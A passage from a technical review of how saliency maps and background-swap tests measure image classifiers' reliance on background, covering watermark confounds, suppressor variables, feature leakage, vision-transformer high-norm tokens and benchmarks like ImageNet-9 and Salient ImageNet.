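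To separate brightness from edges, they reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retrained the networks. The photographs kept the same information and edges, and the networks performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution of the area it covered, whatever the training data. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks, but showed no clear change for the networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, probably because they respond more to edges.

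Reversing the code is equivalent to replacing a black baseline with a white one. Clark and colleagues attribute their overall result to salience, meaning how strongly something stands out in the picture. For three of the five methods, distance from the baseline seems to describe the result more exactly, because a watermark stands out just as much under either code.

Their second experiment changed the brightness of entire photographs. They stored 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. For one group of networks, they made lightness predict the class by darkening half of the animals and brightening half of the vehicles. The AUROC of those networks fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when lightness stopped predicting the class. But four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more attribution in brightened photographs and less in darkened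 ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave lightness extra attribution in altered photographs only when lightness had predicted the class in training.

These results cast some doubt on the Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP maps that Li and colleagues produced for Location 46, because branches near a camera's flash can be very bright. Recomputing the maps with a white baseline would show how much of the highlighting depends on brightness. The doubt applies less to the Grad-CAM maps from the same site, because the Grad-CAM formula does not include pixel brightness.

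Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or any other class activation map. They took absolute values, so evidence against a class counted as importance. Their local test used only one watermark design and one small type of network. They also did not measure the attribution on the cats and dogs themselves, so the animal could have been brighter than the watermark even in maps where the watermark was bright.

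### Background that corrects another reading

A classifier can also have a good reason to use background that is unrelated to the label. Suppose that coyotes are paler than bobcats and that the light varies from one photograph to the next. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a coyote and $-1$ for a bobcat, and let $d$ be the strength of the light. The brightness of the animal and of the ground are then

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d.$$

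A coyote in light of strength 3 and a bobcat in light of strength 5 both give an animal reading of 4, so that reading alone cannot distinguish them. Subtracting the ground reading gives $x_1-x_2=s$, which always identifies the animal correctly. The ground reading is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical link to the label but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

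A gradient map of this classifier is misleading. The weights are $+1$ and $-1$, so a map of absolute values shows the ground as brightly as the animal. Integrated Gradients can be even more misleading. The score for "bobcat" is $x_2-x_1$, so with a black baseline the bobcat photograph gets attributions of $+5$ for the ground and $-4$ for the animal. A map of only the positive values would then highlight only the ground, although the label is correct and the ground has no connection with the species.

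The classifier does rely on the ground in the sense that changing the ground alone would change the score. Pasting the coyote onto the brighter ground gives $4-5=-1$, or "bobcat", so this classifier would also fail a background-swap test. But the ground is not a spurious correlation, and removing it would make the classifier worse.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a version with Gaussian noise. The noise has standard deviation $s_1$ in the informative feature and $s_2$ in the suppressor, with a correlation of $c$ between the two. In the best possible classifier, the weights satisfy

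$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, this ratio is about $-1.01$, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in absolute value than that of the only informative feature. If the informative feature has means of $\pm1$, the classifier has an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 13.2% for one that ignores the suppressor.

Wilming and colleagues prove that several common methods assign importance to the suppressor. These include gradients and pixel flipping, which removes features and measures the loss in performance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that LRP reduces to the model's weights when the model is linear, so it has the same problem. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many popular methods also did poorly on generated data with suppressors.

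The covariance between each feature and the model's output assigns no importance to the suppressor. In the coyote example, the output $s$ is unrelated to the ground reading $d$. But covariance describes a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset, so it can't replace the saliency map of a single photograph.

It is unclear how often suppressors explain highlighted background in real photographs. Learning suppression would have helped the balanced networks of Clark and colleagues, because a watermark can cover part of the animal. If suppression were the main cause of the highlight, these networks should have given the watermark more attribution than networks trained without watermarks, but they gave it less.

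### Places where the object appears in other images

If a network must recognise coyotes anywhere in the frame, its input gradient may be large even where a photograph has no coyote, because a coyote-like change there would affect the score. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) calls this feature leakage, because features from other training images appear in the current image's map.

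Experiments with BlockMNIST showed that gradient maps can highlight parts of an image that the network does not rely on. Each BlockMNIST image has two square blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains a square crossed by lines, which is the same for both classes. The networks labelled 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Even so, the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, both in a ResNet-18 and in a simpler network without convolutions.

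Shah and colleagues then put the digit in the top block of every image. Networks trained on these images had gradient maps that highlighted the digit but not the null block. The null block had not changed, so its lines and corners cannot explain the earlier highlight. The difference was that no training image now had a digit in the bottom block.

A further result fits this explanation. When Shah and colleagues tested the networks trained on top digits on images with the digit at the bottom, accuracy dropped to about 55%, barely above chance. The networks had learned to respond to digits in only one place, so their gradients were small everywhere else. This differs from how people often assume convolutional networks work, which is that they respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears.

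Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified dataset in which each image consists of $d$ blocks. The signal is in one block chosen at random from the first half, and the other blocks contain only weak noise. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they show that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. With ten blocks, four-fifths of the gradient map would fall on blocks where that image has no signal.

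Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value avoid leakage onto black pixels, but real backgrounds are rarely black. On BlockMNIST, leakage also occurred with Integrated Gradients, LRP, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image), guided backpropagation and occlusion (which covers one small patch at a time). The occlusion result suggests that parts of the null block affected the score somewhat, even though blanking the whole block rarely changed the label.

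Adversarial training largely removed the leakage. On BlockMNIST, all six methods produced maps of the adversarially trained networks that marked the digit and suppressed the null block. This may be because adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes, including faint digit-like marks in the wrong place. Shah and colleagues leave the mechanism in deep networks as an open question.

They found a similar contrast on photographs, using a test that ranks each image's pixels by the size of the gradient. They trained some new networks on images that kept only the top-ranked pixels, and others on only the bottom-ranked pixels. If the gradient identifies what matters, the top pixels should be more useful. This was true for adversarially trained networks. But for standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom pixels were more useful whenever the images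 kept less than about 40% of the pixels. The test assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original ones. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

At a camera site, leakage would probably put attribution wherever animals often walk, such as along a trail. It is less likely to explain a branch that is highlighted only at a new site. Leakage occurred on BlockMNIST even though the test and training images came from the same distribution, so it can happen without a shift. Shah and colleagues did not test whether a shift makes it worse. They also did not test Grad-CAM, in which a position can be bright only if a channel is active there.

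### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

Vision transformers can highlight plain background for a reason that has little to do with its content. These networks cut the image into patches and turn each one into a list of numbers, called a token. They also add a class token, which collects information about the whole image. Each layer updates every token with a weighted average of the others. The class token's weights on the patches in the last layer form an attention map, which many people read as a saliency map.

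In some transformers, around 2% of the patch tokens have a much larger norm, or overall size, than the rest. The class token attends strongly to these tokens, so a few patches of empty sky can appear brighter than the animal in an attention map. Darcet and colleagues (2024) found that these tokens occur at patches that closely resemble their neighbours. They proposed that the network discards the redundant local detail and uses the tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

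*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed much of this for DINOv2-Giant, a large transformer trained without labels. A simple classifier could identify a patch's position from its token 45.5% of the time for normal tokens but only 7.6% for high-norm ones. A simple classifier could identify the whole image's class 50.0% of the time from normal tokens and 68.3% from high-norm ones. The bright patches in the attention map therefore contain useful information, but most of it comes from elsewhere in the photograph.

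Direct evidence comes from moving the artifacts. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP seemed to produce the high-norm tokens. They could make the tokens appear in any patches they chose, even in the shape of a heart, by copying the activity of such neurons to those patches and setting it to zero everywhere else.

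Moving the high-norm activity to an extra token outside the image made the attention maps much cleaner, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% for the smaller model and 76.4% for the larger one. Removing the activity altogether lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 20%. The network therefore needed to keep the information, but could keep it in the extra token instead of the patch of sky.

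Darcet and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy, training the network from the start with extra blank tokens called registers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that registers removed the artifacts from DINOv2-Giant's attention maps. Across four sizes of DINOv2, models with registers were also 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate on ImageNet.

The artifacts affect both attention maps and feature maps, but the two do not always match. Feature maps plot the norm of each patch's token. Baxevanakis and colleagues show examples from DINOv2-Large where the attention map has a bright artifact and the feature map is much cleaner, so a bright patch in an attention map does not prove that the token has a high norm. Attribution methods built on attention can have the same problem. The ResNets that Li and colleagues tested have no patch tokens, so this mechanism cannot have produced the branches in their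 maps.

Darcet and colleagues linked high-norm tokens to large models with more than 300 million parameters. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in smaller models, including the base version of OpenCLIP, where they were at least as common as in a much larger version. The original DINO and the small and base versions of DINOv2 did not have them, so size alone does not determine whether they arise. High-norm tokens also appeared in two families of transformers that process the image at several resolutions, but there they had little or no link with redundant patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues say the cause is still unknown.

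Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, propose a different role for high-norm tokens. They broke token activity down into simpler features and found that those from high-norm tokens mostly concerned background and texture. Removing the five most active of these changed the network's representation of the image by only 0.31%, compared with 48% for features from registers.

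This is weak evidence about the artifacts in attention maps. Varma and colleagues studied one layer of the small version of DINOv2, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found no such artifacts in that model's output. Varma and colleagues also selected the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, which may not have had unusually high norms. Jiang and colleagues saw a large loss of accuracy in OpenCLIP, which suggests that tokens with unusually high norms matter much more.

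None of these experiments compared familiar and shifted photographs. If the link with redundant patches holds, the tokens would have more places to appear in photographs from a new site with more open sky or sand, and fewer in photographs of tangled branches.

### Shortcuts that researchers found with saliency maps

The watermark results matter beyond cats and dogs because one of the best-known shortcuts in the field was also a watermark. As Clark and colleagues recount, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one of the classes. They concluded from the map that the classifier relied on the watermark.

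Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings, and the watermark was bright in the maps from every group of networks. They argue that the map in the horse example would probably have looked similar even if the classifier had ignored the watermark. They raise the same concern about medical images, where brain lesions and cancerous cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue. A map could highlight a lesion because of its contrast, and the doctor would take this as a sign that the classifier works.

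This is a good argument against treating such a map as proof, but it does not show that the shortcuts were imaginary. In the confounded networks, the shortcut was real and the maps highlighted it. Someone who noticed the bright watermark, counted how often it appeared in each class and tested the network without it would have reached the right conclusion. The maps of the balanced networks also highlighted the watermark, so someone relying on the maps alone might have tried to repair networks that had nothing wrong with them. The count and the test would have distinguished these networks from the confounded ones.

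The wolf and husky example from Ribeiro and colleagues is more convincing because it does not depend on the saliency map. Across 60 photographs, the classifier's predictions varied with the presence of snow, which is direct evidence that it relied on the snow. LIME, the method used in that example, also differs from the five methods that Clark and colleagues tested. It works by hiding patches of the image, so it should assign almost no importance to a patch that never affects the output, however bright the patch is. It could still assign importance to a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the label but helps the model cancel noise in other features.

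It is an open question whether the criticism extends to class activation maps. In a network that averages over positions, a position is bright in the map only if it adds to the class score, so a watermark cannot be highlighted just because its pixels are pale. It could still be highlighted if the channels respond to its edges and add a similar amount to the score of every class, which would leave the probabilities nearly unchanged. Researchers could test this with few changes to Clark and colleagues' design. They would train a network of this type on the three datasets, keep the signs in its maps, and compare the attribution on the watermark with the change in the class probabilities when they remove the watermark.

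## How background focus and background reliance are measured

The watermark experiments showed that the regions a map highlights can differ from the features a classifier relies on, so each needs its own measurement. Some measures compare the map with a mask drawn around the object. Others hide or restore the pixels that the map ranks highest and track the class score. A third group changes the background and checks whether the prediction changes, without using the map.

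### Where the map falls

The simplest measure is the background share. If $M_i$ is the positive attribution of pixel $i$, and $O$ is the set of pixels inside the object's mask, then

$$\text{background share}=\frac{\sum_{i\notin O}M_i}{\sum_i M_i}.$$

The background share depends on the size of the object. For a map that is equally bright everywhere, it is 75% if the object fills a quarter of the image and 95% if the object fills a twentieth.

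Enrichment, which Clark and colleagues used for the watermarks, corrects for size:

$$\text{enrichment}=\frac{\sum_{i\in O}M_i\big/\sum_i M_i}{|O|/N},$$

where $|O|$ is the number of pixels in the mask and $N$ the number in the image. A uniform map has an enrichment of 1 whatever the object's size. Chapagai and colleagues computed enrichment for the whole chest area of a radiograph, so a map could score well in their study without marking the disease.

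Suppose a coyote fills 25% of a photograph at a familiar site and gets 60% of the attribution. At a new site the animals are farther away, so a coyote fills 5% of the photograph and gets 20% of the attribution.

| | Familiar site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image the coyote covers | 25% | 5% |
| Share of attribution on the coyote | 60% | 20% |
| Background share | 40% | 80% |
| Enrichment of the coyote | 2.4 | 4.0 |
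| Average brightness on the coyote, divided by average brightness on the background | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The last row shows that the map's weighting toward the animal's pixels hardly changed. Nearly all of the change in the other two measures comes from the coyote's size. The background share doubles, which could be misread as the map moving off the animal, and enrichment rises, which could be misread as the map becoming more focused on it.

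If objects are smaller at the new site, raw background share is therefore a misleading sign that the map has shifted away from the object. It can still measure how much of the evidence for a class came from the background. In a class activation map, whose values add up to the class score, a share of 80% means that 80% of the positive evidence came from background positions, however small the animal is.

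Enrichment has its own bias towards small objects. Its highest possible value is 1 divided by the object's share of the image, which is 4 for the near coyote and 20 for the distant one. A few photographs with tiny animals can therefore dominate the average for a whole set. Comparing photographs with similar object sizes avoids both problems.

The pointing game checks only whether the brightest point of the map falls inside the object's mask or box. If it does, the map scores a hit, and the hit rate is the percentage of hits. The hit rate is easy to understand, but a map can score a hit with 90% of its attribution on the background. Object size also affects the hit rate, because a randomly placed peak would hit a large object more often. People miss sometimes too. When Chapagai and colleagues compared maps with radiologists, the points the radiologists chose fell inside the reference outlines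 88.8% of the time.

Another common measure is intersection over union (IoU). It keeps the part of the map above some threshold, often half of the maximum, and divides the area that this bright region $A$ shares with the mask by the area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap O|}{|A\cup O|}.$$

IoU penalises coarse maps of small objects. If the bright region covers 20% of the image and lies entirely within an object that covers 25%, the IoU is 0.8. If the same region contains all of an object that covers 5%, the IoU is 0.25, even though the brightest point may be on the object.

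This affects the counts of background-driven errors in CLIP, which Agarwal and colleagues based on the IoU of each map with an object mask and with a background mask. Suppose an object covers 5% of the image and the map's bright region covers 10%, with 4% on the object and 6% on the background. The IoU is 0.36 with the object mask but 0.06 with the background mask, because the background is so large. If the higher IoU decided the category, this error would count as object-driven even though most of the bright region is on the background. If the object shrank to 1% of the image and the bright region stayed at 10%, the IoU with the object mask would be at most 0.10, close to the 0.09 with the background mask. Part of the rise in background-driven errors for small objects could therefore come from the measure.

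Even a perfect mask cannot show where the information in a bright region came from. Wang and Lu (2026, *Inference Dynamics*) compared a network's internal activity on an image with its activity on a copy that lacked one cue, such as the background. In deeper layers, the difference was less concentrated at the cue's original location, but the cue still affected the prediction. A map taken from the last layer could therefore highlight the coyote's position because of evidence that came from the bush. The background share would then understate the model's reliance on the background.

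### Whether the marked pixels matter

Insertion and deletion curves test the map against the model instead of a mask. An insertion curve, as in the camera-trap study by Li and colleagues, tracks the model's output as the top-ranked pixels return to a blurred or blank image. Let $x_t$ be the image with the top fraction $t$ of pixels restored, and $g_c$ the model's output for class $c$, usually its probability. The insertion score is then

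$$\text{iAUC}=\int_0^1\frac{g_c(x_t)}{g_c(x)}\,dt,$$

where dividing by the output for the intact image $x$ is optional. A deletion curve starts with the intact image and removes the top-ranked pixels first, so a low area is better.

The details of insertion and deletion tests vary a lot between studies. Agarwal and colleagues revealed pixels on a blank canvas for insertion and replaced them with random noise for deletion. They changed about 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps, or about half the image in total, and tracked accuracy over many photographs instead of a probability. Scores from this procedure are not comparable with those Li and colleagues reported.

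Two maps can also rank differently on the two curves. On ImageNet, Agarwal and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with M2IB, an attribution method designed for models like CLIP. Grad-CAM had the better deletion score, 0.342 against 0.363, but M2IB had the better insertion score, 0.335 against 0.268. One explanation is that an image can contain redundant features. If a coyote's head and legs are each enough to identify it, restoring the head immediately restores the coyote score, but deleting the head changes it little.

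A more basic problem is that the edited images are themselves out-of-distribution, because few classifiers have been trained on photographs that are sharp in some places and blurred or noisy in others. When the score falls after a deletion, the model may have lost evidence or reacted to the edit itself. The hole can also reveal what was deleted, since removing exactly the coyote's pixels leaves a coyote-shaped hole.

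Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured one such leak. They trained a classifier on objects on black backgrounds, so it could not learn from scenery, then tested it on photographs with the object's bounding box covered. It chose the correct class about 23% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. They attribute this to the size of the box, which differs between classes.

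Measured background reliance can depend more on how a blurred image is restored than on which model is tested. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) audited 72 classifiers using pairs of pictures that showed the same object on different backgrounds. The audit revealed both pictures in a pair in parallel and recorded how far the model's scores for them differed at each stage. The pictures either sharpened gradually as a whole or appeared region by region. Both methods started and ended with the same pictures, but the average difference in scores was about 1.8 times as large when the pictures appeared by region.

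Most of that increase did not reflect the effect of the background in the finished pictures. The part of the response that agreed with the final difference hardly changed, while the response in pairs with almost no final difference grew more than fourfold. Ranking the 72 models by total response gave nearly unrelated orders under the two versions, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.26 for two kinds of background change. These measurements were not insertion scores, but insertion curves probably have the same problem because they also depend on a model's output for half-revealed pictures.

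Insertion scores are especially hard to compare between models of different accuracy. Suppose one model gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the intact photograph and 10% on the blurred one, while a weaker model gives 20% and 10%. If both maps are useless, and the probability rises in a straight line as pixels return, the first model still scores 0.50 and the second 0.15, because the insertion score is the area under that line.

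| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Area without scaling | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Area scaled to the intact photograph | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The stronger model scores better without scaling, but scaling reverses the order, even though neither map contains any information. A shift causes the same problem for a single model, because its probabilities usually change at the new site. Misclassified photographs can score above 1 on the scaled version, because if a bush misled the model, the correct class may have a higher probability before the bush is restored than after.

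A fairer comparison would subtract the score that a random pixel ordering gets with the same model and photographs. In the example, this would give zero for both models. The half-restored images would still be unnatural, a problem that Shah and colleagues avoided by training new networks on the edited images.

Neither insertion scores nor overlap with a mask can measure reliance on the background. That requires a test that changes the background.

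### ImageNet-9 and background swaps

Xiao and colleagues built the standard test of this kind, ImageNet-9. It groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from a photograph of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a photograph of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy:

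$$\text{background gap}=\text{accuracy on Mixed-Same}-\text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

Both versions contain pasted objects with rough edges and traces of the old background, so the subtraction should remove most of the effect of pasting.

| Training images | Unedited | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |
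| ImageNet photographs of the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 43.6% |

For the network trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy falls by 19.9 points from the unedited pictures to Mixed-Rand. Only 6.0 of those points come from changing the background's class. The rest come from pasting the object and giving it a different background of its own class. Comparing only the unedited and random versions would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the background's class.

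Across the models Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes alone. In their tests, neither the number of classes nor the number of photographs explained much of this difference. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but they also tended to have smaller gaps. A model can therefore learn more from backgrounds and still be harder to mislead with them.

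An average over random backgrounds is a poor measure of the worst case. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. The most misleading insect backgrounds made the classifier label up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

*Noise or Signal* reports that a standard classifier needs the background to label about 35% of the images correctly. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every image that the classifier labels correctly when unedited and incorrectly in Mixed-Rand, where the object is pasted onto a background from a random class. It therefore includes errors caused by the pasting itself.

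The gap is also a net figure. If a background swap makes ten correct predictions wrong and corrects ten others, the gap is zero even though the background affected twenty images. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the model's predictions on the two versions of each object. You's audit counted a model as relying on the background for an image if the model was correct with a same-class background, and a random-class background either changed the predicted label or lowered the correct class's probability by at least 0.20.

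Wang and Lu define reliance on a cue as the drop in the predicted class's score when they remove the cue, whether or not the label changes. This measure detects background that contributes to the score without deciding the label. But shifting every class's score by the same amount leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so it is safer to measure the change in probability or in the difference between two class scores.

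### Noise on the object or the background

Background reliance can be measured without cutting and pasting parts of images, by adding noise to them instead. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) collected RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has masks for the whole object and for any of 18 attributes it shows, such as wings and wheels. They added random noise to either the object or the background and measured the model's accuracy. A model that uses mainly the object should do worse when the noise is on the object than when it is on the background.

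The raw difference between the two accuracies is hard to compare between models. A model that is barely affected by noise has high accuracy both ways and a small difference, whatever it relies on. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide by the largest difference possible at that level of accuracy. If $a_{bg}$ and $a_{fg}$ are the accuracies with noise on the background and on the object, and $\bar a$ is their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

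$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

RFS runs from $-1$ to 1, and a higher value means the model is more sensitive to the object. A model with accuracies of 80% and 60% has a difference of 20 points and an RFS of 0.33. A model with accuracies of 95% and 85% has a difference of 10 points but an RFS of 0.5, because the difference cannot exceed 20 points when the average accuracy is 90%.

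On average, the models were more sensitive to the object than to the background. This varied widely by class, though, and on pictures of ships the models were often more sensitive to noise in the background. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, much lower than standard ResNets. This is a reason to be cautious about judging models by how tidy their maps look, because adversarial training also removed the stray highlights in the BlockMNIST experiments.

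Moayeri and colleagues compared RFS with Grad-CAM, measuring the IoU between each model's maps and the object masks. The average IoU was similar across models, although their RFS differed widely. When the researchers sorted photographs by how much brighter the map was on the object than on the background, the lowest-ranked ones showed models using water to identify ships, and twigs and bird feeders to identify birds. Maps can suggest which background features to test, but their average overlap with the object is a poor way to rank models by background reliance.

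*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) extends the noise test to many more classes. Drawing masks for a million photographs would be expensive, so Singla and Feizi used the internal features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to make them. For each class, they picked the five features that contributed most to the class score. Workers viewed the five photographs that activated each feature most strongly, along with heat maps, and decided whether the feature was part of the object, a separate object or background. The feature's heat maps then served as masks for 65 photographs of the class.

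The study covered 232 classes, with 1,160 pairs of class and feature and 52,521 photographs. Workers judged 160 of the pairs spurious. "Core" here means part of the object, unlike the environment-based definition used for camera sites. For a standard ResNet-50 and the class "drake" (a male duck), noise on any spurious feature lowered accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any core feature lowered it by less than 5%.

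*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) expanded the set to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found at least one spurious feature for 357 of them. It also corrected a flaw in the original comparison, which had measured the effects of the two kinds of noise on different photographs. The new measure, called relative core sensitivity, uses noise inside and outside the same mask and combines the two accuracies with the RFS formula. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but their accuracies differed by 9 points when the noise was outside the mask.

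Across 42 models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 on this measure and transformers 0.23, and CLIP transformers used without further training had the lowest value. This seems to conflict with RIVAL10, where many transformers did well. The noise level may explain the difference, since model rankings may change with it. Singla and colleagues used only one level, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Moayeri and colleagues used seven levels from 0.12 to 0.82, and found that transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets at low levels but became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise increased.

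Noise tests have other weaknesses. Noise on a bush leaves the bush recognisable, so it may not affect a model that relies on bushes. A model that ignores scenery may still react to the noise itself. When the object is small, background noise also covers far more of the picture than object noise does, but Moayeri and colleagues got similar results after equalising the total amount of noise. Both benchmarks also include photographs that ImageNet models saw in training, so the scores are a better guide to performance on familiar images than at a new camera site.

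### Recent results

You's 2026 audit used the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand pictures to test 24 existing ImageNet classifiers and 48 networks trained on ImageNet-9 with different kinds of background. It also compared several scores for finding images on which a model relied on the background. The plain difference between the model's outputs for the two finished pictures did best, with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.930 for the best score based on gradual revealing. This score had an advantage because the definition of reliance uses the same two pictures. Even so, a more complicated score seems unnecessary for finding images on which a particular swap matters.

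One background swap can miss reliance that another would reveal. The audit also took pairs where changing the background had almost no effect and corrupted their backgrounds in other ways. For some of these pairs, the model then predicted a different label or gave a much lower probability. The plain difference did not help predict which pairs would change, with an AUROC of 0.316, where 0.5 is chance.

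Karl Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether a set of backgrounds that is difficult for some classifiers is also difficult for others. The study used eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from a large photo collection. Each pairing matches every kind of object with a different kind of background, such as trucks with the sea. Li chose the pairing on which twenty classifiers did worst, then tested twenty other classifiers on it with new photographs.

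Pasting can change a prediction even if the background stays the same, so Li also pasted every object back onto its own surroundings. A classifier stayed in the main comparison only if this changed its number of correct answers by at most 8 out of 800. Fourteen of the twenty passed. Their accuracy was 43.7% on the hardest pairing, 50.3% on random pairings, and 57.7% on the easiest pairing. The three tests used the same objects and backgrounds, so the 14-point range comes entirely from how they were paired.

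Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea caused much of the difficulty. Without those objects and backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. Rarity does not fully explain the difficult cases, because buildings appear in 37% of the collection's airplane photographs. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy lost the most accuracy.

Comparing each scene with plain grey helps separate the effect of removing a useful background clue from the effect of adding a misleading one. Among the classifiers that chose the pairing, airplanes on buildings did 51 points worse than airplanes on grey, and airplanes on clouds did 4 points worse. Hardly any scene did better than grey, so most of the harm in these pictures came from what the new background added. Dogs were almost unaffected by any background, another sign that a single figure for a model hides large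 differences between classes.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied how similar the object and background were. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated scenery, and inserted objects from 918 classes. To measure the distance between two classes, they compared the weights that ten trained classifiers use for them. In all 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as distance increased, and was 9 to 19 points lower for the most dissimilar pairs than for the most similar.

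Using classifiers to define the distance is somewhat circular, but distances based on independently trained networks gave the same decline. Distances based on words did not, so the decline depends more on visual similarity than on meaning. Some backgrounds, especially scenes with human surroundings, became easier with distance. Replacing the original backgrounds with plain ones lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. With the object removed, six representative models still predicted its exact class, out of 1,000, 13.3% of the time on average.

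The CLIP benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues adds evidence about model design, although it depends on saliency maps. With small objects, background-driven errors made up 50.7% of all errors for a model that divides images into 32-by-32-pixel patches, compared with 30.5% for a similar model with 16-by-16 patches and the same training data. Larger patches also produce coarser maps, which could inflate the count. But Moayeri and colleagues found that RFS, which is measured without maps, was lower with larger patches, so at least part of the effect is probably real. The rate of background-driven errors fell only slightly with model size, from 35.5% to 33.8% to 32.7% across three models trained on another shared dataset.

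These tests use different classes, object sizes and editing methods, so their figures cannot be combined into a trend from 2020 to 2026. They show that many recent image classifiers still rely on the background. This reliance varies with the object and scene more than any single average can show.

You's study tested whether reliance measured on edited images predicts failure under a real change in the data. It used simple generated scenes in which wall colour predicted an object's shape during training. Across 52 saved versions of the networks, how much more a network responded to the wall than to the shape correlated at 0.936 with how much accuracy it lost when the link was reversed. This is strong evidence for the principle, but the scenes were much simpler than photographs, and the test reversed the same cue that the measure had changed.

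### Reading a map together with a swap

A map and a background swap on the same photograph can give four combinations.

| | The prediction survives the swap | The swap changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Map mostly on the object** | The model probably relies on the object, at least with the backgrounds tested. | The map missed the model's use of the old background, or the new background misled the model. |
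| **Map mostly on the background** | The background raised the score without deciding the label, or the highlight came from the method or the image. | The model probably relies on the background, as the map suggests. |

When the saliency map highlights the object and swapping the background doesn't change the prediction, the main uncertainty is whether a different background would have changed it. Testing several backgrounds, including some chosen to be difficult, gives more confidence than testing one.

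If the map is on the object but the prediction changes, the next step is to paste the object back onto its own background. If that also changes the label, pasting is the likely cause. Otherwise, testing the object on plain grey can help separate the remaining explanations. If the model still fails, it may have needed the original background. If it fails only in front of a building, the building probably misled it. Bersch and colleagues describe how this can happen in a vision transformer, where in some errors many individual patches pointed to the correct object but the final prediction did not.

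Saliency maps are easiest to misread when they highlight the background but the predicted label stays the same after the background is replaced. In the coyote example with two readings, half of the map at the new site is on the bush. Replacing the bush with neutral scenery lowers the probability of "coyote" from 73% to 62% but doesn't change the label. The model therefore relied partly on the bush, as the map suggested, but a test that recorded only labels would have missed this. If the probability had not changed, the highlight would more likely have come from the method, the image or evidence common to all classes.

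When the saliency map highlights the background and the prediction changes, the two tests agree, and the model is a reasonable candidate for retraining. The background could still be useful, like the ground that helped a classifier correct for the light. Counting how often each kind of scenery appears with each label in the training data would help distinguish this from a spurious correlation.

The correctly labelled camera-trap photographs with highlighted branches belong in the bottom row of the table. Li and colleagues did not swap the backgrounds, so we cannot tell from their maps which of the row's two cells the photographs belong in.

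## Whether the maps warn anyone of the failure

Someone inspecting a classifier before use might notice that its saliency maps highlight the background and decide not to deploy it. Later, at a new site, a user might suspect that a particular prediction is wrong because its map looks odd. Researchers have tested the first use by planting a cue in the training images, so that they know what the classifier relies on. They have tested the second by checking whether the maps for wrong predictions differ from those for correct ones.

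### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

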